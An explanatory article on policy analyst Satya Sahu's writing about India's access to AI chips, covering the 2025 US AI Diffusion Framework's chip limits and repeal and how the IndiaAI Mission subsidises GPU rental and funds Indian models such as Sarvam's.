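# Satya Sahu on India's AI compute policy and the IndiaAI Mission

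## Who Satya Sahu is and what his argument rests on

Satya Shoova Sahu is an Indian policy analyst who has written on semiconductors, export controls and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), mostly for the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. His main statement on how India should obtain AI chips is a short article from January 2025. Earlier that month, the outgoing Biden administration had issued the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that limited sales of advanced AI chips by country and by company. The rule included a figure of 50,000 chips that looked like a ceiling for all of India.

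In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, Sahu and Rao (2025) argued that the rules did not limit India to 50,000 GPUs (graphics processing units), the chips most used to train and run large AI models. On their reading, India could import far more than the 10,000 to 18,000 that its government then planned to deploy. The tradeoff was closer alignment with the United States. The US government would want assurances before it approved the largest shipments, and Indian companies that built data centres on those terms would find it costly to leave the American ecosystem later. For the long term, Sahu and Rao wanted India to lay the groundwork for open hardware, in particular RISC-V, an open standard for a processor's basic instructions that anyone may use without a licence fee.

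The United States rescinded the rule in May 2025, so the limits the article analysed no longer apply, but the designers of the best AI chips are still mostly American.

### Career and writings

Sahu has an honours degree in arts and law from the National Law School of India University in Bangalore and a graduate certificate in technology policy from the Takshashila Institution, according to Takshashila's biography page, *Satya Shoova Sahu*. He worked at Takshashila as a research analyst in the High-Tech Geopolitics programme and curated its newsletter, Technopolitik. According to an older Takshashila biography, he also taught modules on semiconductors and AI governance in the same certificate course. He now works for The Asia Group, a consultancy headquartered in Washington. The firm's profile, *Satya Sahu*, lists him as an associate in the New Delhi office, where he supports its South Asia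 practice.

He seems to have left the analyst's post before he wrote the article on the American rule. *A Primer on AI Chips* (Prasad and Sahu, 2024), published in November 2024, already describes him in the past tense.

Few of Sahu's writings bear on compute. The earliest is *A Pathway to AI Governance* (Reddy, Pai and colleagues, 2023), which Sahu wrote with Bharath Reddy, Nitin Pai, Rijesh Panicker and Sridhar Krishna. It appeared in November 2023, with a second version in June 2024. A six-author paper on the impact and governance of AI followed in March 2024, and the primer, written with Ashwin Prasad, on 13 November. Prasad is the Rao of the January article, since Takshashila uses both forms of the name. According to the Technopolitik archive, the pair wrote about the American rule twice, in an explainer on 16 January 2025 and in the article on the 50,000 figure on 31 January. Sahu and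 Panicker also wrote a blog post on strategy for what they called a fractured RISC-V ecosystem. The Takshashila Institution lists at least one paper under Sahu's name alone, but it is about hardware backdoors in chips.

Nearly all the work discussed here is joint, and none of the main papers identifies who wrote which part. The order of names doesn't help, because Takshashila's website lists Sahu first on the January article and the newsletter lists Rao first. The themes that recur when the co-authors change are a better guide to Sahu's own views. The five-author document, the primer and the January article all treat dependence on a dominant foreign supplier as a problem and look for alternative hardware, and the blog post with Panicker discusses RISC-V directly. Sahu is the only person named on all four, so it is fair to treat the interest in open hardware as his own, though colleagues tend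 to share opinions. The reading of the American rule is as much Rao's as his. Little can be said about his part in the five-author document beyond the fact that he put his name to it.

Another Sahu, Shatakratu Sahu, worked on Indian technology policy over the same period at Carnegie India, the Indian centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Carnegie India's *Shatakratu Sahu* page describes him as a former senior research analyst there. A citation to "Mohanty and Sahu, 2024" almost certainly means Shatakratu Sahu and Amlan Mohanty, then his colleague. It could refer to either Mohanty and Sahu (2024), *India's AI Strategy*, a February essay, or Mohanty and Sahu (2024), *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a November paper. The two Sahus are easy to confuse because Shatakratu Sahu also co-wrote Bhandari, Kumar and colleagues (2024), *A Tech Policy Planning Guide for India*, which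 has a chapter on access to compute, and because Mohanty took part in the roundtable that reviewed the Takshashila document.

### Compute, and why India has to import it

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. Mohanty (2024), in *Compute for India*, points out that people use the word for the capacity to calculate, for the hardware, and for a unit of measurement, and that a fuller definition also includes data centres and software. Two officials who disagree about how much compute India has may therefore be counting different things.

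Training is the stage at which a model learns. Prasad and Sahu explain it with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers gather up to several terabytes of text and convert it into numbers. They feed the model part of a sentence, the model predicts what comes next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers according to how wrong the prediction was. A single round can take billions of calculations, and one pass through all the text takes many billion billion. If the data are broad enough, the result is a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, from translation to reading medical records.

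Most of those calculations are multiplications of large tables of numbers, and many don't depend on each other's results, so separate chips can do them at the same time. GPUs suit this work because they were designed for video-game graphics, which also require many simple calculations in parallel.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, gives an idea of the quantities. Mohanty puts its training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, meaning the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second and runs for 3,640 days. With 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to

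3,640 × 86,400 × 10^15 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 operations,

which matches the figure of over 300 billion trillion in the primer. On one Nvidia V100, a GPU of that period, the job would have taken 355 years by Prasad and Sahu's account, and OpenAI used 10,000 of them. Simple division gives 13 days. The primer gives about 34 and does not explain the difference. Some loss is normal, though, because chips that train one model together must keep exchanging results and sometimes wait for each other. Prasad and Sahu accordingly argue that investment in the connections between chips can matter as much as investment in the chips.

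A national total of GPUs is therefore a poor guide for policymakers to whether a country can train a large model, because 10,000 chips spread over a dozen sites and rented to hundreds of customers cannot do the job of 10,000 in one connected cluster. GPT-3 is also small by present standards. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, updated in November 2026, says that frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips.

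Answering a request with a finished model, which engineers call inference, takes less computing than training the model, because the model no longer has to be adjusted. Small models run on a laptop, while the largest still need data centres, and the total computing needed grows with the number of users. In May 2024, Mohanty reported anecdotal evidence that most Indian startups used compute to run AI and seldom to train foundation models. If so, much of India's demand at the time did not require giant clusters.

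It also bears on which chips India needs. In a table comparing processors, Prasad and Sahu rate GPUs as only average for inference and call them the only hardware ready for training. The claim about training is too strong, since their own text says Google trains models on its own chips, called TPUs. But the table helps explain why Sahu kept returning to alternatives to GPUs, because a country that mostly runs models has more kinds of chip to choose from than one that trains them.

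Whatever India chooses, it has to buy from abroad. Epoch AI describes a supply chain in which a few companies, most of them American, design AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the leading ones. The specialised memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, and the most complex manufacturing machines come from ASML in the Netherlands. None of these companies is Indian. Reddy and colleagues stress that India has a large workforce of experienced chip designers, but they found that its AI industry relied mainly on computing power from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. An Indian startup that rents from an American cloud company doesn't have to buy chips, but it is just as dependent on American suppliers.

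### The IndiaAI Mission in Sahu's writing

The IndiaAI Mission is the government's attempt to make this scarce hardware affordable in India. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about Rs 10,372 crore (a crore is ten million), then worth some $1.3 billion, including about Rs 4,568 crore for compute. The government approves private cloud companies as suppliers and subsidises the GPU time that startups, researchers and universities rent from them. It also funds Indian AI models. The first target was 10,000 GPUs, and by mid-2026 Business Standard put the number available at more than 38,000.

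Sahu has made a handful of remarks about the Mission in joint papers, but he does not appear to have published an assessment of it in an article, an interview or a press quotation. He discussed hardware policy with Prasad in the All Things Policy podcast episode *Why is AI Hardware a Policy Concern?*, but its published description covers the subject in general and does not mention the Mission.

The most pointed comments are in the primer. Prasad and Sahu cite the Mission as a sign of how far Nvidia, the leading GPU company, has made its product the default choice, and write that about half of the outlay was for procuring GPUs. They ask why the government chose GPUs, say that infrastructure under such a programme ought to be "future-proof", and warn that reliance on a single vendor brings high switching costs and strategic dependence. These are fair questions to raise at the start of a programme,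 but they are not findings about how it worked. "Procuring" is also a poor description of a scheme in which private companies supply the chips and the state subsidises their use.

The June 2024 version of the five-author document has a more sceptical passage, which discusses the general idea of a public supercomputer and does not name the Mission. Reddy and colleagues call a supercomputer from which startups could rent time a possible interim measure, but note that GPUs were scarce and that a newer generation could leave the machine's users slower than their competitors. They thought smaller, bespoke models and "a more targeted and modest domestic compute capacity" would be enough for the social and governance problems that India wanted AI to solve.

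That judgement matters because the reassurance in the January 2025 article depends on how much compute one thinks India needs. Sahu and Rao compared what the American rule allowed with what the Mission planned. A single approved company could have deployed chips with the processing power of up to 100,000 Nvidia H100s in 2025, more than five times the upper end of the government's plan. The comparison with the plan is sound, but the plan was a budget decision, and nobody had good figures for demand. Mohanty heard from Indian technologists that 10,000 GPUs was conservative, and from others that even those might go unused. Reddy and colleagues conceded that India had no reliable measure of its existing capacity and no accurate estimate of future need.

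Sahu and Rao also wrote that modest capacity would stop being enough if there were clear geopolitical advantages to building artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. A government that expected such advantages would want larger models and much larger clusters, and the margin they found under the American limits would shrink.

Sahu's former colleagues reached the same conclusion as he did on the narrower question of whether the rule would have left India short of chips. After the repeal, Reddy, Panicker, Pranay Kotasthane and Prasad argued in Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* that Indian companies had still had ways to get all the chips they needed. They welcomed the repeal anyway, arguing that the framework would have hurt the future movement of capital and talent, a harm the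 January article does not mention.

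## How India could import AI chips under the US rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, released the AI Diffusion Framework on 13 January 2025. The rule would have required a licence, or an exemption from one, for sales of advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. Sahu and Rao wrote about it first in a Technopolitik explainer and then in the article on the 50,000 figure. They were right that India was not limited to that number, but their account differs from the rule's text in several places. Overall, the rule made chips easier for India to obtain than they suggested, but harder to use freely.

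### India's place in the second tier

The Framework sorted countries into three tiers. Companies based in the United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, could buy chips for use in those countries with few limits. The most restricted tier consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, for which BIS would refuse applications by default. India was in the middle tier with most of the world. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, a February 2025 brief from a defence research institute in New Delhi, points out that this tier included both Singapore, a trusted American partner, and Yemen.

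Indian commentators took the placement as a snub. Pranay Kotasthane, deputy director of the Takshashila Institution, said the rule did not seem to be "a big deal" for India's supply of chips, in remarks the institution reprinted as *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in The Hindu*. He thought India's absence from the list of trusted partners was the bigger story, and guessed that leaks of chips to Russia were the reason.

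### How the rule counted chips

The regulation set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which Sahu and Rao call Total Processing Power. To get a chip's TPP, one multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP.

The limit for a second-tier country was 790,000,000 TPP. Dividing by 15,840 gives 49,874 chips, hence the figure of 50,000. The article's other round numbers come from the same calculation. The TPP figures below are from AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an online archive of AI policy.

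| Route | Who held the allowance | Limit in TPP | H100s at 15,840 TPP each |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Validated End User, end of 2025 | Each approved company, per country | 1,582,500,000 | 99,905 |
| National Validated End User, end of 2026 | Each approved company, per country | 4,272,750,000 | 269,744 |
| National Validated End User, 2027 | Each approved company, per country | 5,064,000,000 | 319,697 |
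| Individual licences, 2025 to 2027 | The whole country | 790,000,000 | 49,874 |
| Small orders, each year | Each company | 26,900,000 | 1,698 |

The IDSA brief disputes the conversion. Nvidia also advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which the chip reaches by skipping over zeros in the data (sparsity). The brief argues that BIS wanted the highest figure a manufacturer claims. In that case, each H100 would count as 31,664 TPP, and India's country limit would allow only about 25,000 chips.

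The US government almost certainly meant the lower speed. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet issued with the rule, gives the limits as roughly 1,700, 50,000 and 320,000 advanced GPUs, and only the lower speed produces those numbers for an H100. Even 25,000 would have exceeded the 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs that the IndiaAI Mission then planned, so the answer to the title question is the same whoever is right.

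Because the limits counted processing power, a buyer of stronger chips could have fewer of them. Sahu and Rao illustrate this with Nvidia's newer B200, which they rate at about 2.2 times the H100. At that ratio, an allowance of 100,000 H100s becomes

100,000 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 45,500 B200s.

The published figure of 43,500 implies a ratio of 2.3. The Takshashila Institution's later article on the repeal gives 2,250 trillion operations a second for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200. That makes the ratio 2.27 and the result about 44,000, so the error is small.

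Each B200 uses more of India's TPP allocation than an H100 does, and Sahu and Rao warn that choosing B200s "could exhaust India's TPP allocation faster". But 44,000 B200s have the same nominal processing power as 100,000 H100s, so a buyer who used the whole allocation would get the same total with either chip. A smaller number of strong chips is easier to connect into one cluster for training a large model, while a larger number of weak ones is easier to spread across sites and customers. TPP also does not measure memory or the links between chips, so a company near its limit would have had good reason to buy the newest hardware it could afford.

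The paper's warning about using up the quota early applies more to the country limit than to the limit for approved companies. For an approved company, chips that failed or that it resold stopped counting towards the limit, so it could replace old hardware with new. For the country limit, BIS intended to count all the chips it had licensed since the start of 2025, and the text of the rule has no similar allowance for chips that had gone out of use.

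### The routes into India

Sahu and Rao describe four routes and call National Validated End User (NVEU) status the cornerstone. A company that owned a data centre could apply to BIS for approval and then import chips for it without a licence for each shipment. The limit on how many chips it could install was to rise every quarter. An approved company could have installed about 60,000 H100-equivalents when the rule was due to take effect in May 2025, and 100,000 only from October.

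These limits applied to each company separately, and chips imported under them did not count against the country's limit of 50,000. Two approved companies could therefore have installed 200,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the rule did not cap the number of approvals. The article gives the limits correctly but sometimes calls them "India's" allocation, which makes the number of chips India could import look smaller than it was.

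US approval was the harder part to secure. Sahu and Rao thought it "implausible" that any company would be approved without assurances between the two governments, given how much computing power was at stake. The text in AGORA is firmer than their forecast, because its paragraph on certification makes an arrangement between governments a condition of eligibility for companies outside the first tier, although another passage provides only that the US "may" seek such assurances. If either government withdrew from the arrangement, the company could lose its status. An Indian company that had spent heavily on a data centre would therefore have depended on relations between India and the US for as long as it wanted to expand.

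It would also have had to meet American security standards. The article mentions FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's security programme for cloud services, and physical standards from the Department of Defense. In practice these meant:

- a yearly check by an assessor whom the FedRAMP office recognised
- no windows in the main server areas
- either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes
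- background checks on staff, with particular attention to past work for Chinese organisations

Companies had until January 2026 to meet the main security requirements. Sahu and Rao expected large American cloud companies to find FedRAMP High routine and smaller Indian operators to struggle with it, which seems right.

The rule's condition on Chinese suppliers was narrower than the "supply chain independence from countries like China" that they describe. It required removing dependence on Chinese advanced chips and advanced networking equipment, and on equipment and services that US telecoms regulators had listed as a security risk. Joint ventures with Chinese companies had to be reported but were not banned as such. An Indian data centre could still have bought Chinese cooling equipment, for instance. The effect they feared on other Indian industries was more likely in a conglomerate, because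 parts of the same paragraph of the rule extended to parent companies and subsidiaries.

Without NVEU status, a buyer could rely on individual licences, which the article calls one-time licences. The exporter applied with a purchase order, and BIS would presume approval until the country reached 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 GPUs, after which its policy was to refuse. Sahu and Rao explain that this quota was a total for 2025 to 2027, allocated first come, first served, and that a government agreement could double it to 100,000. Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission* wrongly reported a limit on India of 50,000 GPUs "annually". The licence quota averaged a third of that per year, and India could also import chips by other routes.

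Any company could receive up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, and according to the White House these chips did not count against the country's limit. The rule did not restrict this exemption to research, although Sahu and Rao describe it as being for scientific research, drug discovery and other work away from the frontier. The White House mentioned universities and medical institutions as typical buyers, but a commercial cloud company could also have used the exemption if it signed a certificate and respected the general bans on certain users and uses. It could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries, because the limit applied to the ultimate parent company.

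This matters more for the Mission than the article suggests. The Mission gets its GPUs from private companies, and eleven companies importing 1,700 each could have brought in 18,700 H100-equivalents in a single year without a licence or an agreement with the US government. That would have covered the Mission's whole plan at the time. Each company would have had a fairly small cluster, which suits renting to startups much better than training a very large model.

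The last of the four routes was General Validated End User status, a 2007 scheme for exports with both civilian and military uses. The Framework restated the scheme and named the two countries where companies could use it, China and India. The authors wrongly wrote that the Framework did not explicitly address the scheme, and they doubted its relevance after India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. Their caution about relying on it was still sensible, because the Framework gave it no TPP limit and did not explain how chips imported this way would have interacted with the NVEU limits.

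The article omits a fifth route. Cloud companies from first-tier countries could apply for universal status and then place up to 7% of their total AI computing power in any one second-tier country. In a Business Standard column, a researcher at the XKDR Forum, an Indian research group, estimated that the largest firms were each adding over 100,000 chips a year, which would have allowed each firm to place more than 7,000 a year in India. Sahu and Rao were writing mainly about what Indian companies could import, so the omission is understandable. But Indian AI companies already rented most of their computing power from American firms, so this route may have mattered most to them.

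### How far the limits exceeded India's needs

The limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents applied only to individual licences. A single approved company could have added 320,000 by 2027, bringing the total to about 370,000. That total excludes small orders, a second approved company and the American cloud firms.

Sahu and Rao compare the NVEU limit with Colossus, the supercomputer of Elon Musk's company xAI, which then had 100,000 H100s. Under that limit, one Indian company could in theory have built a cluster three times as large.

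They write that Meta's training cluster for Llama 3, its 2024 family of language models, used 350,000 H100s, which contradicts their description of Colossus as the largest public AI cluster in the world. The 350,000 was probably the total number of H100s that Meta planned to own. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 50,000 H100-equivalents to train its R1 model. That looks like a disputed estimate of the chips DeepSeek held. It is also hard to reconcile with the Takshashila Institution's article, in which Sahu's colleagues say that R1 took a fraction of the compute used for OpenAI's best models.

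Neither error makes the idea of a 50,000-chip ceiling correct, but they make a given number of chips seem less capable than it is. A reader who believes that one good model takes 350,000 GPUs will think the Mission's 18,000 are hopeless for training. If the real requirement is far lower, the Mission's plan was less modest than it looked, provided that enough of the chips were in one place.

The comparison with Colossus has a different problem, which is that Sahu and Rao do not mention the Framework's limits on training AI models. An approved company needed permission from BIS to use its data centres in India to train the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) the developer keeps private. The threshold depended on the best openly published model, so a company could train anything that took less computing than a model of that quality.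 It could also run finished models for customers, and it could adapt an advanced model if the extra training came to no more than a quarter of the original. The rule did not restrict openly published weights. These limits would hardly have mattered for translation tools or medical assistants, but they would have mattered a great deal to an Indian company that hoped to compete with OpenAI.

The Mission also later raised its target to 100,000 GPUs. If these were all H100s, they would be twice the basic country limit and would have used up the doubled limit, leaving no licences for other Indian buyers. If they were all B200s, they would amount to about 227,000 H100-equivalents. Small orders and chips that arrived before 2025 would have reduced the number that needed licences, but a plan of that size would probably still have required a government agreement or at least one NVEU approval.

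### What Sahu and Rao advised

In the short term, they wanted New Delhi to prioritize NVEU approvals for strategic AI projects and help Indian companies invest in meeting American standards. They also wanted it to negotiate assurances through iCET, the US-India initiative on critical and emerging technology, and through the Quad, which joins the two countries with Japan and Australia.

The Mission's original plan didn't strictly require any of this, because so many of the chips could have come in as small orders. The authors also had a diplomatic reason for seeking NVEU approval, which they considered India's main chance to show that it was a reliable partner. Their advice makes most sense as preparation for larger needs. Negotiating with Washington takes time, and a company that waited until it needed 100,000 chips would then have had to wait for certification.

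The article is less convincing on regulatory capacity. Sahu and Rao argue that converting between chip types would require real-time tracking by industry and government, and that India was not equipped for this. But under the rule, exporters had to calculate the TPP of each licensed shipment, approved companies had to report their chips twice a year, and BIS kept the running total for each country. The system did not depend on figures from the Indian government, though the government would have wanted its own for planning.

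### The repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the Framework. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, records that BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement later. The country and company limits therefore never took effect.

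The four colleagues who welcomed the repeal in the Takshashila Institution's article a week later objected mainly to the Framework's design. They cited Kotasthane's argument that it broke Tinbergen's rule, the economic principle that each policy goal needs its own instrument, by using export controls to protect America's lead in AI, its security, its companies' sales and its foreign policy all at once. They also explained how India might have lost investment and talent under the Framework. Multinational companies run large engineering offices in India, known as global capability centres. If such an office had to seek authorisation for chips, or risked refusal once India reached its limit, its parent company might put the most advanced work in a first-tier country instead.

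This is a good objection, but the colleagues give no figures for the likely loss, and the exemption for small orders would have spared many of these offices.

They also argued that the government should reconsider its focus on buying GPUs, since Indian companies were now free to buy all they needed. That follows only if the government's sole purpose was to secure supply. The Mission also makes GPU time cheaper, and startups that could not afford an H100 in April 2025 still needed that help in June, even though they were free to import one.

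The repeal made the advice to seek NVEU status obsolete. Measuring chips by TPP outlasted the Framework because TPP was already part of US export rules. The authors' expectation that very large shipments would depend on agreements between governments also outlasted it. IDSA's *From Diffusion to Discretion* describes how Trump, immediately after scrapping the Framework, announced deals that let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import advanced chips in large numbers. *Fathoming America's plan to manage AI proliferation*, by Prasad, Reddy and Panicker in *The Hindu*, predicted that controls would persist in other forms, and they have. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added licensing checks for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but not India (EconoTimes, *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers*, 2026).

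## How the IndiaAI Mission subsidises GPUs and Indian models

The IndiaAI Mission deals mainly with the cost of GPUs. Sahu's joint papers are mostly about the power a few companies hold over everyone who needs computing, and the Mission has adopted only some of the papers' proposed remedies.

### What Sahu and his co-authors asked of the state

Reddy and colleagues divide the AI supply chain into four stages: data, computation, models and applications. They worry most about companies that control several stages, as Google does with its own chips, data, cloud service, models and apps. An Indian startup that rents computing from such a company may also have to compete with it for customers. The company can impose restrictive contracts or charge high fees for moving data to another provider.

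The authors therefore want the state to keep the cloud market competitive through light regulation, and to help Indian providers with tax breaks, subsidies and preferential procurement. They also recommend "sovereign computing resources", meaning clusters and data centres for military and government work that industry and universities could also use. For models, they would rather the state give regular grants to established open-source projects, Indian or foreign, than pay to reinvent them. Participants in their roundtable suggested funding open models for people the market does not serve, such as patients who cannot afford the oral cancer screening they need.

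They took a cautious interest in Open Cloud Compute, which the non-profit initiative People+AI launched in May 2024 to bring small Indian data centres into one marketplace. They thought it might weaken the large cloud companies, but that whoever ran the network could distort the market, and that a few big suppliers might come to dominate it anyway. The Mission's portal also gathers many suppliers in one place, but the government runs it and pays part of the bill.

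Prasad and Sahu recommend considering two alternatives to GPUs. Application-specific chips (ASICs), such as Google's TPUs, do a narrow range of work very efficiently but can't easily switch to anything else. Engineers can reconfigure field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) after manufacture, and Prasad and Sahu rate these best for running finished models.

Software makes it hard to switch from Nvidia. Most developers learned to program GPUs with CUDA, Nvidia's free but proprietary platform, and code written for it does not run directly on rival chips. AMD's open-source alternative, ROCm, has less support, though it includes a tool for converting CUDA programs. Nvidia's fast links between chips also work only with its own hardware, so choosing its GPUs determines much of the network as well. Prasad and Sahu suggest incentives for Indian cloud companies to adopt open networking standards. Reddy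 and colleagues suggest using India's chip engineers to build software that lets AI programs run on other hardware, but concede that the idea needs more study.

According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), the Mission's suppliers offer chips from Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia. But 14,376 of the 18,693 chips in the first round, or 77%, were Nvidia H100s and H200s. Offering other vendors' chips does little to reduce dependence on Nvidia if most of the chips are still Nvidia's and most users' code is still written for Nvidia's system.

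### Bids, prices and applications

On 16 August 2024, the government invited cloud companies to apply. Nineteen applied and ten passed the technical stage, according to the minister's reply to parliament in MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). MeitY, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, runs the Mission. Companies bid an hourly price for their chips, and the lowest bid, known as L1, sets the rate. Approved companies can later offer new chips or revised prices.

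In the first round of bidding, prices averaged Rs 115.85 an hour for all GPUs and Rs 150 for the more powerful ones. The ministry said the Rs 150 price was 47% below the market, which implies a market price of about Rs 283. A 40% subsidy then reduces the Rs 150 to Rs 90. On these numbers, competitive bidding lowered the user's hourly price by about Rs 133, more than twice the Rs 60 taken off by the subsidy.

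Officials and newspapers usually quote a price of about Rs 65 an hour, which is close to the average for all chips after a 40% subsidy. That figure is misleading for anyone who wants an H100. Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models* gives Rs 92 for an H100, which is about Rs 150 minus the 40% subsidy.

Applicants register on the portal, prove they are eligible, and submit a short proposal with a list of the hardware they need. Applications then follow one of two tracks, according to the Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research centre at the Indian Institute of Science. The faster track is for unsubsidised requests of up to 50 GPUs and 5,000 GPU-hours. On this track, established researchers receive GPUs automatically if any are free, while students need their institution's endorsement and startups need clearance from a government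 startup hub. Larger requests, and all requests for a subsidy, go to a committee that considers the project's clarity, national importance and social benefit, and the team's experience. The committee can approve a subsidy of up to 40%.

The quick track is small, since 50 GPUs use up 5,000 GPU-hours in about four days. It also excludes the subsidy, so a startup that cannot afford the full rate has to wait for the committee even if it needs only a few chips.

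### Who pays for Sarvam's chips

Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, received the largest early allocation. The government selected it in April 2025 to build an open-source language model with 120 billion parameters, or weights. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported that Sarvam would get 4,096 H100s from Yotta Data Services, an Indian cloud company, with a subsidy of Rs 98.68 crore on a project cost of Rs 246.71 crore:

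98.68 ÷ 246.71 = 40%.

That would leave Sarvam to pay Rs 148 crore. But the same article reports that companies building foundation models get a 100% subsidy, and that the 40% limit applies to other work. The government Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (February 2026) puts the financial and compute support for Sarvam at Rs 246.72 crore, the whole cost.

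The funding terms suggest how both figures can be right. According to a release by NeGD (2025), the ministry's e-governance division, model builders receive grants and compute credits as their projects reach milestones, and further money in return for equity. The Free Press Journal, citing the Economic Times, reported that Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of debt that must later convert into shares. The state most likely paid 40% as an ordinary subsidy and the other 60% as an investment, although neither official document gives that split.

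Model builders may pay no cash for their chips, but at least one is giving the state shares in return. The expected stake was 1 to 2% of a company valued at about $1.5 billion, or $15 million to $30 million. That is roughly what the state put in, whether the debentures covered Rs 148 crore (about $17 million at Rs 87 to the dollar) or the full Rs 246.72 crore (about $28 million). Founders had expected to give up more, and three of them told Das (2025), in *AI Firms Getting GPU Sops May See Govt at the Table*, that the ministry was considering stakes of 2 to 4%.

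Equity gives taxpayers a return if the company succeeds. It also gives the government a financial interest in one competitor, though Reddy and colleagues wanted it to keep the market open to all. Grants to open-source projects, which they preferred, would avoid this conflict of interest but bring in no money.

The allocation is large enough for serious training. At Rs 140 an hour, the rate that Business Standard gives for an H100, the full sum buys

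2,467,100,000 ÷ 140 ≈ 17.6 million GPU-hours,

or about six months on all 4,096 chips. Even if the chips ran at a third of their rated speed, Sarvam could do more than sixty times the computing that went into GPT-3.

### From 10,000 GPUs to 38,000

The Mission's first bidding round brought in 18,693 GPUs, exceeding its target of 10,000. By May 2025 the total was above 34,000, from 14 suppliers. The latest official figure is "more than 38 thousand", from Digital India's undated release *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, on a government page last updated in October 2026. India aims to have 100,000 by the end of 2026, according to Outlook Respawn (2026). A bidding round under way in October would add 10,000, but the total would still be less than half of that target.

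These totals count the chips that companies have agreed to rent out on the Mission's terms, not the chips the Mission brought to India. Of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round, 14,461 were already running in the bidders' data centres, so the scheme at first mostly made existing hardware cheaper to rent. The totals also mix strong and weak chips, so they are not a count of H100-equivalents. One official gave example rates of Rs 168 an hour for AMD's MI300X and Rs 57 for Intel's Gaudi 2.

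### How many are in use

By November 2025 the Mission had allocated 22,754 GPUs, about two-thirds of those available. The Centre for Society and Policy counts 194 users on the portal, including 62 researchers and academic institutions, 42 government bodies, and 55 startups and small businesses. The centre takes this as evidence that compute is reaching the people it was meant for. But 194 users seems few for a country of India's size, and Sarvam alone held the equivalent of 18% of the allocated chips. Committed subsidies came to about Rs 440 crore, a tenth of the Rs 4,568 crore set aside for compute.

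More recent accounts are less favourable. In October 2026 a senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Later that month, in Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon called India's domestic compute capacity "severely underutilized" despite the subsidised rates, and predicted that its data centres would mainly serve foreign cloud customers. Their judgement covers the whole Indian data-centre boom, so it does not measure use of the Mission's portal. Press reports in 2026 said that more than three-quarters of GPUs were idle. That figure is hard to compare with the two-thirds allocated in November, because an allocated chip may sit idle before a project starts or after it ends.

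Some users blame the terms for the low use of the chips, so low use does not prove a lack of demand. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, that the seven-day cap on leases puts longer jobs at risk, and that startups which promise customers fixed prices can't absorb sudden rises in the cost of compute. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, complained of unreliable service and said that many of the available GPUs were better suited to running models than to training the largest ones. Idle Gaudi chips at another company, for example, don't help a researcher who needs a thousand connected H100s for three months.

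Kate estimated that training still used about 80% of GPU-hours, but over 60% of the startups asking for access wanted to run models. This is the best argument for the officials' view that demand will catch up, because running models takes more computing as the number of users grows. Their view is still a forecast, and many of those startups may prefer an American cloud with developer tools and technical support.

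Government spending has been slow too. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that a parliamentary committee had criticised funding gaps and slow spending on the Mission. The Mission's allocation for 2026-27 fell by half. Business Standard (2026) reported that the ministry blamed the cut in its overall budget on low expenditure earlier in the year. Spending is low partly because use is low, since the state pays a share of GPU time only when somebody rents it.

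The government is now changing that arrangement. It will probably encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates, to keep them profitable until Indian demand grows. In the current round it also plans to buy five years' worth of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply. If that means every hour on 10,000 GPUs, then at the average L1 price of about Rs 115 the cost would be

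10,000 × 43,800 hours × Rs 115 ≈ Rs 5,040 crore,

which is more than the Mission's original compute budget. Users would pay some of it back, and the government may have a smaller commitment in mind. But the risk would move from the companies to the state. Until now a supplier lost money when its chips were idle, and under the new terms the taxpayer would. Officials would need much better evidence of future demand than Reddy and colleagues could find in 2024.

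### What the models show, and what "sovereign" means

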